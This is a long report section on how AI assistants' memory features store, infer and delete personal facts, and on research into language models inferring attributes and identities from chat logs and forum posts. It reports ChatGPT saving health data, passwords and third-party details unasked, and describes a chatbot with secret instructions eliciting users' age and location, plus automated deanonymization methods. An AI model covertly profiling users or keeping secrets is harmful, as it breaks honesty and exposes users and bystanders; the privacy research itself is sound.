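Outsiders know most about the first design because users can download their ChatGPT data, including the notes, and give it to researchers. Dash and colleagues analyzed data from 80 people in the United States and Europe who had obtained their histories under European data protection law. The 2,050 notes came from 65 of them; the other 15 had none. The researchers found the notes by searching for the bio program's update confirmations, then traced each note back to the user message before it.

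The researchers searched those user messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget" to find out who had started each note. They found such words in 84 cases, or 4%, and counted the other 96% as started by ChatGPT. A keyword search will miss requests that use other words, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The keywords they list are also all English, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search could also count a question about a grocery store as a request to save a note. But even if it found only one request in five, ChatGPT would still have started about 80% of the notes.

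OpenAI's documents allowed this. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but that the model was trained not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. Dash and colleagues checked the second claim by giving GPT-4o each note along with the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. GPT-4o labelled 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, the kinds the law protects most strongly. Health data was the most common of these kinds.

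Seven percent of 2,050 is about 144 notes. Even if these included all 84 requested notes, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 others without a detected request. But the true shares could be well above or below 28% and 7%, because the labels are uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74%.

Small shares of notes can also affect many people. Although 7% of the notes held special category data, 54% of participants had at least one such note, and 35% had one about their health. With about 32 notes per person, spread evenly and independently, the expected share of people with at least one would be higher still:

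1 − 0.93³² ≈ 90%

The lower actual figure suggests that the sensitive notes were concentrated among some users, or that many users had few notes of any kind.

The researchers also found "psychological" content in 52% of the notes, though most of these notes are less intimate than the word suggests. GPT-4o found desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, in 73% of them and emotions in 14%, or about 7% of all notes. One note recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. GPT-4o and the human labellers agreed on the psychological labels 93% of the time, so these are more reliable than the legal labels.

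### Whether the notes were true

A saved note can also be wrong. Dash and colleagues examined how closely each note followed what the user had written, and reported that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's context. They based this figure on how many of a note's words also appear in the user's earlier messages and notes. The overlap was 47% when they compared each note with only the message that triggered it.

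Word overlap is a weak test of whether a note is true, because a long history contains most common words anyway and the comparison included earlier notes that ChatGPT had written. In a second, more informative test, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. On a sample of 50, the human labellers agreed with it about 94% of the time.

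On these figures, nearly a quarter of the notes went beyond what the user had written. Some additions were small. For example, when a user asked for cheap meals that give more energy through the day, ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. Some apparently unsupported notes were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that the researchers did not show to GPT-4o. One recorded the name of a user who had uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter.

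### A larger and quicker count

Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, repeated the exercise, using GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works, such as a wish for concise replies with bullet points. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them, which supports Dash and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT wrote most notes without being asked.

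Much of the rest was identifying detail, with names in 14.6% of the notes and locations in 4.2%. Garimella classed 84 notes (0.7%) as "highly sensitive", a group that covers matters such as addiction, immigration status and domestic violence. This group is much narrower than the special category data that Dash and colleagues counted, so the 0.7% does not contradict their 7%.

Garimella also looked for kinds of information that OpenAI had said ChatGPT should not keep. Twenty-three notes contained medical records, and the ones Garimella checked were very specific; one listed six medicines, most with doses. Two notes contained working credentials: a database password from a student's homework, and a token that would give anyone access to an account with an analytics company. In both cases the user had typed the secret to get help with a technical problem, and ChatGPT kept it after the problem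 was over.

Garimella also found identifying information about someone other than the user in 703 notes, or 5.8%. These notes belonged to more than a quarter of the users and included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. The people described could not have known about the notes, and only the user could open the list to delete them.

Several notes can together identify someone even if each reveals little on its own. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at a named company and whose wife Maria is expecting a second child. Among the 577 users with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of identification and 2.3% at high risk. Nobody tested these ratings by trying to identify the users.

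Garimella presents the work as a first pass. It took a few hours with AI coding tools, cost less than $10 and did not include a systematic comparison with human labels. Dash and colleagues were more careful but studied a tenth as many people, all regular users recruited through a platform for paid research. Both analyses found that most notes are ordinary and that users had requested almost none of them. Neither can show what the 2026 system keeps, because that system also writes summaries from past chats and can draw on email and files.

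### How the other assistants compare

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and help pages from Google, Meta and Microsoft are the main company documents on how memory worked in the other assistants by late 2026.

| Assistant | Default | What it draws on | What the user can see and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Varies by plan and region; new memory off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | Past chats, saved notes, instructions, stored files, connected apps | Summary page with corrections; sources under some answers |
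| Claude | On for personal plans | Chats, and tasks in Anthropic's Cowork | List of topics to read, edit or delete |
| Gemini | Past chats on; other Google apps off until connected | Past chats; Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube once connected | Summary page to read, edit or delete |
| Meta AI | Saves details automatically | Chats across linked accounts, profile, location, activity on Meta's products | List of details to delete; notice after each save |
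| Copilot | On where available | Chats; activity on Bing, Edge and MSN | List of saved memories to delete |

Claude's memory changed from summaries to separate entries, the reverse of ChatGPT's change. Claude used to summarize the user's chats every 24 hours. It now saves short files on individual topics during a chat, so a changed deadline is available in the next conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, chat shares this memory with Cowork, a product that carries out office tasks, so Claude can draft an update in Cowork for a manager the user has described only in chat.

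Separate entries are easier to check than a summary. Anthropic says the list under "Topics" shows everything Claude remembers, while OpenAI does not say this about its summary page. But on paid plans Claude can also search old conversations, under a separate setting, so it may still find a fact that is missing from the topics.

Google's main advantage is the data it already holds. In August 2025, 9to5Google reported that Gemini's setting for using past chats would be on by default. Users must consent before Gemini can connect to Gmail, Photos and other services, a feature called "Personal Intelligence". To include Photos, they must first turn on face grouping and select their own face. For a long time, users had no single place to see what Gemini remembered. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that a new page lets users read, edit and delete this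 information. The page is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

Meta draws on behaviour outside conversations. Its assistant began remembering details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024 (Meta, *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*, 2025). It also uses the person's age, gender, location and interests, which Meta infers from the posts and advertisements they look at. In June, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that Meta would add activity on other businesses' sites and apps, starting in July in the United States and several other countries. Users can turn off that personalization, but Meta still collects the data. In October, Meta introduced new models with an "active memory" of earlier conversations, according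 to El Khyat (2026) in *Meta's new AI wants to remember everything you tell it*.

Meta AI's list of remembered details covers only part of what shapes its answers, so a user could delete every entry and still get answers that reflect their age and interests. The same is true of Copilot while a setting called "One shared experience" is on. With that setting on, Copilot chats also affect what other Microsoft services show. Microsoft gives the example of a user who chats with Copilot about a vacation and then sees matching content on Bing and MSN.

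Some users can move an assistant's memory of them to another company. Claude's data exports include all of its memory, and an experimental feature imports memories from other assistants. Meta offers a copy of a person's Meta AI information as HTML or JSON, which other software can read. Importing a profile saves the user from explaining everything again, but it copies any mistakes and gives a second company a ready-made description of the person.

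### How they treat sensitive facts

Anthropic has the most explicit rule. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn such memories on. A person with a gluten allergy might do so to get suitable recipes. After that, a notice appears each time Claude saves a sensitive fact, and turning the setting off removes the sensitive items already in memory. Claude never saves certain facts, such as government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status, even on request.

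Outside its optional Copilot Health feature, Microsoft has designed Copilot not to personalize answers using health information, political views, or attributes such as age, race and sexual orientation. It also tries to remove such content when Copilot draws on past conversations. Microsoft advises users not to enter data that might reveal these things if they don't want the company to use it for its stated purposes.

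The other companies commit to less. Meta says its assistant may need an explicit request before saving details on "certain topics", but does not name them. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Google lists no excluded subjects on its help page for Personal Intelligence, which offers insights about the user's "relationships, and people in your world".

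A rule against storing certain topics works best when users state sensitive facts directly. In the dinner-email example, a filter could refuse to store the user's religion but still keep the details about the early dinner, the pork and the wine, which could suggest it. None of the companies' pages gives a figure for how often sensitive facts are stored despite such rules, and the notes that Dash and colleagues examined show that a model does not always follow them.

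### Deleting one fact

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for dinner ideas and mentions having gout. ChatGPT saves a note about the gout, and the background process adds a line about suitable food to the user's profile. A month later the user regrets having mentioned it and deletes the chat. The fact now exists in several places, each with its own rule in OpenAI's help page:

| Copy of the fact | What removes it | What can remain |
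|---|---|---|
| The chat | Deleting the chat | Any note made from it |
| The saved note | Deleting the note | The chat; a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days |
| The synthesized summary | Deleting the item, or turning off the use of chat history | Information from past chats for up to 30 days after the setting is off; the chats themselves |
| A stored file or an email | Deleting the file, or disconnecting the app | Past chats that used its content |

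Deleting the chat is therefore not enough, because the saved note lasts until someone deletes it. OpenAI advises users to delete both the note and the chat in which they first shared the information, and then to remove the information from the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. On its memory page, OpenAI gives no deadline for erasing the deleted chat and warns that changes can take time to reach every part of the system.

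If a user clears the summary but keeps the chat, the mention of gout may reappear in the summary. OpenAI says that if someone turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Deleting the chats first is safer.

The easiest button to find, "Don't mention this again," reduces how often ChatGPT refers to a fact but leaves the original source in place. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT not to bring up Stan again. To follow that instruction, the system has to keep some record of Stan. This is enough for a user who only finds the reminder painful, but not for one who worries that someone else will read the stored information.

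Deletion in the other assistants has similar gaps. In Claude, deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries that came from it. In the older design it did, because the daily synthesis left out deleted chats. Users of the new version have to find the entry under its topic and delete it separately, or reset the whole memory, which they cannot undo. Pausing memory stops Claude from using the entries and adding new ones, but does not delete them.

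Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still retrieve the information from the app or an old chat. If the information came from an email, deleting that email may not affect Gemini's answers until days later. Meta warns that its assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has recently chatted about it.

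In Microsoft Copilot, the effect of turning off memory depends on the version. In the app released in August 2026, turning off saved memories leaves the existing ones in place. In the previous version, according to Microsoft's earlier privacy instructions, turning off personalization makes Copilot forget them. Microsoft keeps conversations for 18 months by default, unless the user deletes them. For work accounts, Microsoft says that users delete saved memories separately from what Copilot has inferred, which is deleted when they switch off personalization from chat history. If they switch that setting back on within 30 days, the deleted inferences return.

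When the owner of an organization's Claude account turns memory off, existing memories remain, and employees can't view or delete them until the owner turns memory back on. The owner can't open an employee's memories in the settings, but exports of conversation history include them.

A user who expects a question to be sensitive can avoid most of this by starting a temporary chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" at the start. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one and ChatGPT may learn from it. Claude's equivalent, the incognito chat, stays out of both history and memory. Anthropic still keeps a copy for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*, and on a workplace account the employer can export it.

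## How language models infer personal attributes from text and chat logs

Anyone who obtains a user's messages can ask a language model to guess the user's age, country or health. Researchers have been measuring the accuracy of such guesses since 2023, and their results range from nearly always right to barely better than chance. The results depend largely on the attribute, the person and how the researchers determined the right answer.

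### The attack as a formula

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define the attack formally. An attacker holds texts from N users, and t_i is the text that user i wrote. The attacker wants to know k attributes of each user, a_1 to a_k, such as age, location and gender. The true value of attribute a_j for user i is y_ij. The attacker places t_i inside a fixed request P and gives it to a language model M, which returns a guess ŷ for each attribute:

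M(P(t_i)) = (ŷ_i1, ŷ_i2, …, ŷ_ik)

The attacker's accuracy is the share of guesses that match the truth:

accuracy = (1 / (N × k)) × Σ_i Σ_j [ŷ_ij = y_ij]

The square bracket equals 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong. With 100 users and three attributes each, 240 right guesses out of 300 give an accuracy of 80%.

The attacker can reword the request but does not change the model's weights, so the attack needs no training data, whereas the earlier predictions from Facebook Likes did. The formula does not specify where the true values y_ij come from. Some researchers ask the users and others ask a careful reader, and the two methods can give very different accuracies.

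### Cues in an ordinary message

A user might send an assistant this message: "Can you do me a meal plan for next week? I'm on nights till Thursday, the little one won't touch anything green, and the big Tesco shuts at four on Sunday. Keep it simple, I've got my revalidation to write up as well."

The user gives no age, country or job, but the message contains several kinds of cue:

- The topics include night shifts and revalidation, a periodic check that British nurses, midwives and doctors must pass to keep practising.
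- Idioms such as "on nights" and "the little one" suggest British English.
- Knowledge of a place shows in the remark about Tesco, a British supermarket chain. Large shops in England and Wales may open for only six hours on a Sunday.
- A fussy small child suggests a stage of life, and so a likely range of ages.

A reader who combines these cues would guess that the user is a health worker in England or Wales with a young child. The evidence for the job is stronger than the evidence for the child, because few people outside British health care write up a revalidation, while the little one could be a grandchild. Deleting the word "Tesco" would do little to hide the user's location, because the Sunday closing time also suggests England or Wales.

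Language models have the general knowledge to infer personal attributes from indirect cues. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

### What GPT-4 found in Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues were the first to study this kind of inference systematically. They took 520 random public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and looked for eight attributes. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording each attribute they could find, how certain they were, and how hard it was to work out. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, then gave the comments to nine language models.

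GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers would and took 1/240 of the time, or about half an hour instead of 112 hours. They considered this saving the main danger, because a skilled investigator could always have read one person's posts, but reading everyone's would have been too slow and expensive.

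The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, not its chance of being right about any Reddit user. The researchers inferred the labels from the same comments, and the users had not confirmed them, so GPT-4 could score well by making the same mistakes as the researchers. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to mention personal matters, and left out any attribute they could not infer with some confidence. About a quarter of all their original labels were in the easiest grade, where the text more or less states the answer.

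The human readers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for difficult cases, but GPT-4 could do neither. It still inferred many of the 51 attributes that the readers had found only through the name of a forum, such as a forum for the city of Houston. Even after a commercial tool had deleted place names, GPT-4 guessed location correctly about 55% of the time.

Later researchers replaced the readers' conclusions with what people reported about themselves, and forum posts with private chats.

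### ChatGPT histories without the self-descriptions

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, the largest test of this kind, Garimella and Zaman analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. They recruited the participants through a platform for paid online tasks. Participants donated their full histories, from the opening of their accounts to February 2026, and stated their age and country in a survey.

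The researchers first used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to find and remove every message in which a user stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. For example, they would remove a message from someone who called herself a single mother but keep a question about repaying a loan. They then used the same model to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages, with any country in the world as a possible answer.

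Zaman and Garimella report the results as weighted F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the people given a label who deserve it, and recall is the share of the people who deserve a label who get it. The model labelled 237 users as women and was right about 181 of them, a precision of 0.76. As the group contained 360 women, its recall was only 0.50. The F1 score for a label is

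F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. The weighted F1 is the average over all labels, in which each counts in proportion to the number of people it fits:

(360 × 0.61 + 697 × 0.84) / 1,057 ≈ 0.76

The researchers compared the model with two simpler methods. The first gives everybody the most common label. The second uses XGBoost, a standard program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from a user's vocabulary, topics and style.

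| Weighted F1 | Most common label | XGBoost | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The differences look smaller in plain accuracy. The model named the right country for 81% of users, while always answering "India" would have been right for 43%. It identified gender correctly for 76%, compared with 66% for always answering "male". It identified age correctly for 52%, compared with 40% for always choosing 25 to 34. The language model hardly beat XGBoost on age, but XGBoost had learned from other participants, while the language model had seen no examples.

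The model reached a weighted F1 of 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender using only the first 5% of each history. Age required more text. The model needed at least 70% of the history for half of the users whose age bracket it eventually got right and kept right. More text did not always help, since the model correctly identified 94% of Brazilians as Brazilian after a quarter of their history but only 81% after all of it.

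The country result is probably weaker evidence of inference than it looks. The filter removed statements about ethnicity but had no rule about where a user lives. The introduction describes a step that removes names of places and organizations, but the methods section uses that step only to count disclosures. If place names stayed in, some guesses required little inference. Many Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, which this kind of filter would not hide. The gender result is better evidence because the filter dealt with gender directly.

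### Whom the model misread

The model was less accurate for some groups than others. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It correctly identified 95% of the Indians, but only 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis.

Zaman and Garimella looked for the cause in 600 of the short explanations the model wrote before each guess, and found four recurring assumptions. The model treated technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in current software as a sign of youth. All four assumptions could mislead the model about a Pakistani woman in her fifties who writes good English and asks about Linux.

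A model's explanation of its guess is not always the real reason for it, but the errors fit these assumptions. Of the 124 users whom the model placed outside the four countries, it put 98 in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom. Not every error placed people in Western countries, though. The precision for India was 0.88, which implies that the model also mistook about 60 people from the other three countries for Indians.

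### Chats compared with searches and videos

Internet companies have profiled people from their searches for two decades. Zaman and Garimella tested whether chat histories add anything to this by also asking 212 of the Indian participants for their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They had the model guess six attributes from each source. They also knew each participant's caste category but excluded it because they feared that testing it would help legitimize caste profiling.

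| Weighted F1 | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Chats revealed the most about age, education and voting, while searches revealed the most about gender, religion and income. People type direct queries into a search box, such as the name of a prayer or hymn, whereas the evidence in a chat is spread over a long conversation about something else. A company that has both chats and searches, as Google does, could combine them.

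These scores should also be compared with the score from giving the most common answer for everyone. Of the 212 participants, 174 were men, so answering "male" for everyone would have scored about 0.74 on gender. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and in a sample with that share, answering "Hindu" for everyone would score about 0.71, the same as the model's score from ChatGPT histories. The 0.83 from YouTube searches is therefore better evidence that the model detected signs of religion.

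The model failed to identify any of the 18 participants aged 45 or over from any of the four sources. Because it also failed with search and viewing histories, the cause is probably the model's assumptions about older people rather than something specific to chats.

### Conversations about mental health

People who use an assistant for emotional support reveal more sensitive information than their country of residence. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tried to measure how much a single conversation exposes. To avoid using real patients, they took 240 profiles from a large American health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person and instructed it to speak casually and treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 played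 the chatbot without seeing the profile. A separate run of GPT-5.4 then read the conversation and guessed 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

The model found evidence for about nine attributes in an average conversation of 12 user messages. When it guessed an attribute, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile, counting the attributes for which it found no evidence. In the worst case, it recovered 15 of the 21 attributes of a 43-year-old married hospital practitioner, including anxiety, depression and a history of counselling. People in serious distress revealed no more than people in mild distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

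The model's guesses correctly identified at least one of six sensitive attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%. The inference was easier than these figures suggest. One attribute is a distress score with only three levels, so three guesses can cover every possibility, and two others are yes-or-no questions about counselling. Two-thirds of the profiles came from people in moderate or serious distress, and someone who guessed that a person seeking emotional support had a mental health condition would often be right without reading the conversation.

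The researchers also compared their simulated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine attributes on average, but the attributes differed. The level of depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex was apparent in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstates how often people reveal their mental health and understates how often they reveal ordinary biographical facts. Nobody yet knows how accurate the guesses would be for real users, because the transcripts didn't include the speakers' true profiles.

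### Personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality using five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). Evidence on whether language models can infer these traits is mixed.

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people who had also taken a personality test. They trained a small language model to sort users into three levels of each trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all, most clearly for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. From a baseline of one in three, that would bring accuracy to about 48%.

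An AI model that predicted personality traits from chat history reached at most 61% accuracy on any trait, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a report for Euronews. The model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability but badly on conscientiousness, and it improved with longer histories. The researchers considered the risk to one individual small but worried more about propaganda campaigns, which can benefit from a slight advantage repeated over millions of people.

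Models without special training have done worse. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models' ratings correlated at most 0.27 with the participants' answers to a ten-item questionnaire, which accounts for about 7% of the differences in their questionnaire scores. Agreement on exact scores was close to chance. One model gave nearly the same ratings each time the researchers repeated the test, so consistent ratings don't show that a model is accurate.

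Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, got better results by having a chatbot ask people questions. Thirty-three people held 20 short conversations on topics such as whether, after a tiring day, they would rather spend the evening alone or call a friend. The model's scores correlated with those from a standard questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.58. Participants rated both sets of results equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because the group was small and people can find a description convincing even when it doesn't fit them especially well.

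*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) also found a difference between asking and merely reading within a single experiment. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out signs of personality, 0.22 in more natural conversation, and lower still when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant. Most chat histories come from ordinary assistants, so they probably reveal less about personality than the guided experiments suggest.

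A chatbot can also draw out plainer facts by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out where users lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the simulated users were instructed to reveal none of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. A provider or app maker who wanted to profile users could have a chatbot steer conversations this way instead of waiting for users to reveal clues on their own.

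### From attributes to a name

A few attributes can single out one person. An older study by Latanya Sweeney found that the combination of postal code, birth date and gender was unique for 87% of Americans. But until recently, linking an anonymous writer to a name required either structured data or hours of manual investigation.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates identifying people from their writing. It summarizes what the writing reveals about a person, searches for people who fit, compares the most promising candidates and gives no name when it is unsure. The researchers began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to a LinkedIn page, so they could check the answers without exposing anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. They removed names, links and other direct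 identifiers, then gave a model with web access a description of each user. The model named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and cost $1 to $4 per person.

The researchers also tested the software on partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews in which scientists described how they use AI. The software appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand and consider the exact number uncertain. This test is the closest to ordinary use of an AI assistant, because the scientists were talking to an AI and expected not to be recognized.

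A larger experiment searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The software found 45.1% of them when its threshold for answering was set so that 99% of its answers were correct. An older method based on fixed lists of attributes found 0.1%. Increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 gave only modest protection, lowering the share found from 68% to 55% when 90% of answers were correct.

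How much a person had written mattered more. One test linked two halves of people's activity in Reddit's film forums. At 90% precision, the software matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Long chat histories are probably risky for the same reason.

People who link to their LinkedIn page on a forum aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that the software would probably find a smaller share of people who are. They expect wrong answers to stay rare. But every LinkedIn profile in the larger experiment had a matching account, while a real search would often have no correct match. At the strict setting, the software named a wrong account for about 0.5% of profiles. If someone searched for 10,000 people of whom only 100 had an account, and errors stayed at that rate, the software would identify about 45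 people correctly and name about 50 wrong accounts, so about half its answers would be wrong.

### Do the guesses merely restate base rates?

A sceptic could say that these inferences reveal nothing about an individual. If most people who ask about Linux are men, a model that outputs "male" is only repeating a statistic. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) makes the best-known case for such doubts, but it studies a different attack, in which someone who already holds part of a person's record queries a model trained on that record to learn the missing part. It compares this attack with imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling a gap with whatever is most likely given the rest of the record.

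The published attacks performed poorly. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. For race in American census data, that guess was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for imputation and 83% for the best attack that could only query the model. Without access to the model, someone with good population statistics could have worked out almost everything the attacks revealed.

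A fair test of inference from text is whether the model does better than always guessing the most common answer. In Zaman and Garimella's results, it does so by a clear margin for country and a narrower one for gender and age. The model used what each person had written rather than giving everyone the same label. Base rates can explain even less of the identification of forum users, since a random guess among 89,000 accounts would almost never be right. They are a stronger objection to the findings on mental health, which lack a comparison with the most common answer, and to the religion score from ChatGPT histories.

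In a wider sense, the sceptic is right that a model is doing imputation when it infers "nurse" from a question about revalidation, because it fills a gap using general patterns among people. But this doesn't make the guess harmless. Jayaraman and Evans themselves argue that a statistical pattern becomes a privacy risk when it lets someone guess more accurately about an individual, whether or not that individual's data contributed to it.

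One study found that a model helps an attacker most when the attacker knows little. The task was to pick out the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of Texas hospital records. An attacker who had 5,000 sample records and used only imputation, which means guessing the missing attribute from those records, was correct for 62% of the people picked. With 50 sample records, imputation was correct for only 24%, but an attacker who could also inspect the inside of a trained model was correct for 50%. A language model gives a similar advantage to someone with no records at all, such as an employer or a jealous partner, who can use it to infer personal attributes without population statistics.

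### Why a wrong guess can also do harm

Wrong guesses can also harm users, because companies act on guesses without knowing which are wrong. Zaman and Garimella warn that advertisers could use inferred attributes to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. If a system mistakes female programmers for men and older programmers for young ones, those programmers may never see an offer meant for them, and they have no way of knowing they missed it.

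These errors don't average out over time, because a model that treats technical skill as a sign that a user is male will get the same woman's gender wrong in every conversation. Other models may well share the assumption, so another company's model could repeat the mistake and seem to confirm it.

Some wrong guesses are harmful because of the trait they attribute to the user. A user who avoids pork and wine may have gout, but a model could record that they follow a particular religion or have a drinking problem. An employer who believed the record would treat the user as if it were true. To correct it, the user would have to know it exists and might have to disclose the gout.

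Naming the wrong author can harm someone who had nothing to do with the text. Lermen and colleagues' software gave 25 wrong names, and each could have pointed to a real person who had not written the posts. If the posts had described a crime or an affair, or criticized an employer, that person would have had to prove that they did not write them.

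## What is exposed when an assistant uses its memory

Researchers usually measure attribute inference on existing text. When an assistant uses its memory, its replies can also lead the user to reveal more, and the messages it writes to other people on the user's behalf can contain facts those people don't need.

### How a reply draws out the next fact

The user who asked for a meal plan around night shifts might return a month later to ask about poor sleep. An assistant without memory would give general advice or ask about the user's routine. An assistant with memory might suggest going to bed "as soon as you're home from the ward". The user never mentioned a ward, but the guess is right, so they reply that the children's ward is quiet after six and they could leave earlier. The software then saves a summary of the conversation, so its memory now includes the user's workplace, where before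 it had only a hint about night shifts.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) describes a loop in which memory holds an attribute's value or a cue to it, the assistant mentions the attribute, and the user's reaction goes back into memory. The assistant can mention the attribute by stating it, by asking the user to confirm it, or by presupposing it, that is, by giving advice that only makes sense if the guess is true. For example, "Ask your husband to do the school run" presupposes that the user has a husband and a child. People usually don't correct a presupposition that is beside the point, and a summary may then record it as a fact.

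The loop doesn't require a malicious assistant. In their simulations, Kaneko and colleagues instructed the assistant to be helpful and concise, and neither encouraged nor discouraged learning about the user.

### Eighty sessions with and without memory

The researchers took the profiles of 300 adults from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau publishes with protections against identification. Each profile had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each person and made a new request to the assistant in each of 80 sessions. The researchers repeated the simulation with four models as the assistant: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and the open models DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

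In both versions of the experiment, the software summarized every session and kept the summaries. The assistant read them before each new session in one version and never saw them in the other. After every fifth session, the model behind the assistant read all the summaries and guessed the 24 attributes. Because it had a full record in both versions, any difference in its guesses had to come from the conversations themselves.

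The measure of leakage is a weighted form of accuracy:

leakage = (1/300) × Σ_p Σ_a w_a [ŷ_pa = y_pa]

The square bracket counts the guesses ŷ that match the true values y, as in the formula for attribute inference, here for person p and attribute a. An answer of "undetermined" counts as wrong. The weights w_a add up to 1 and are smaller for attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.

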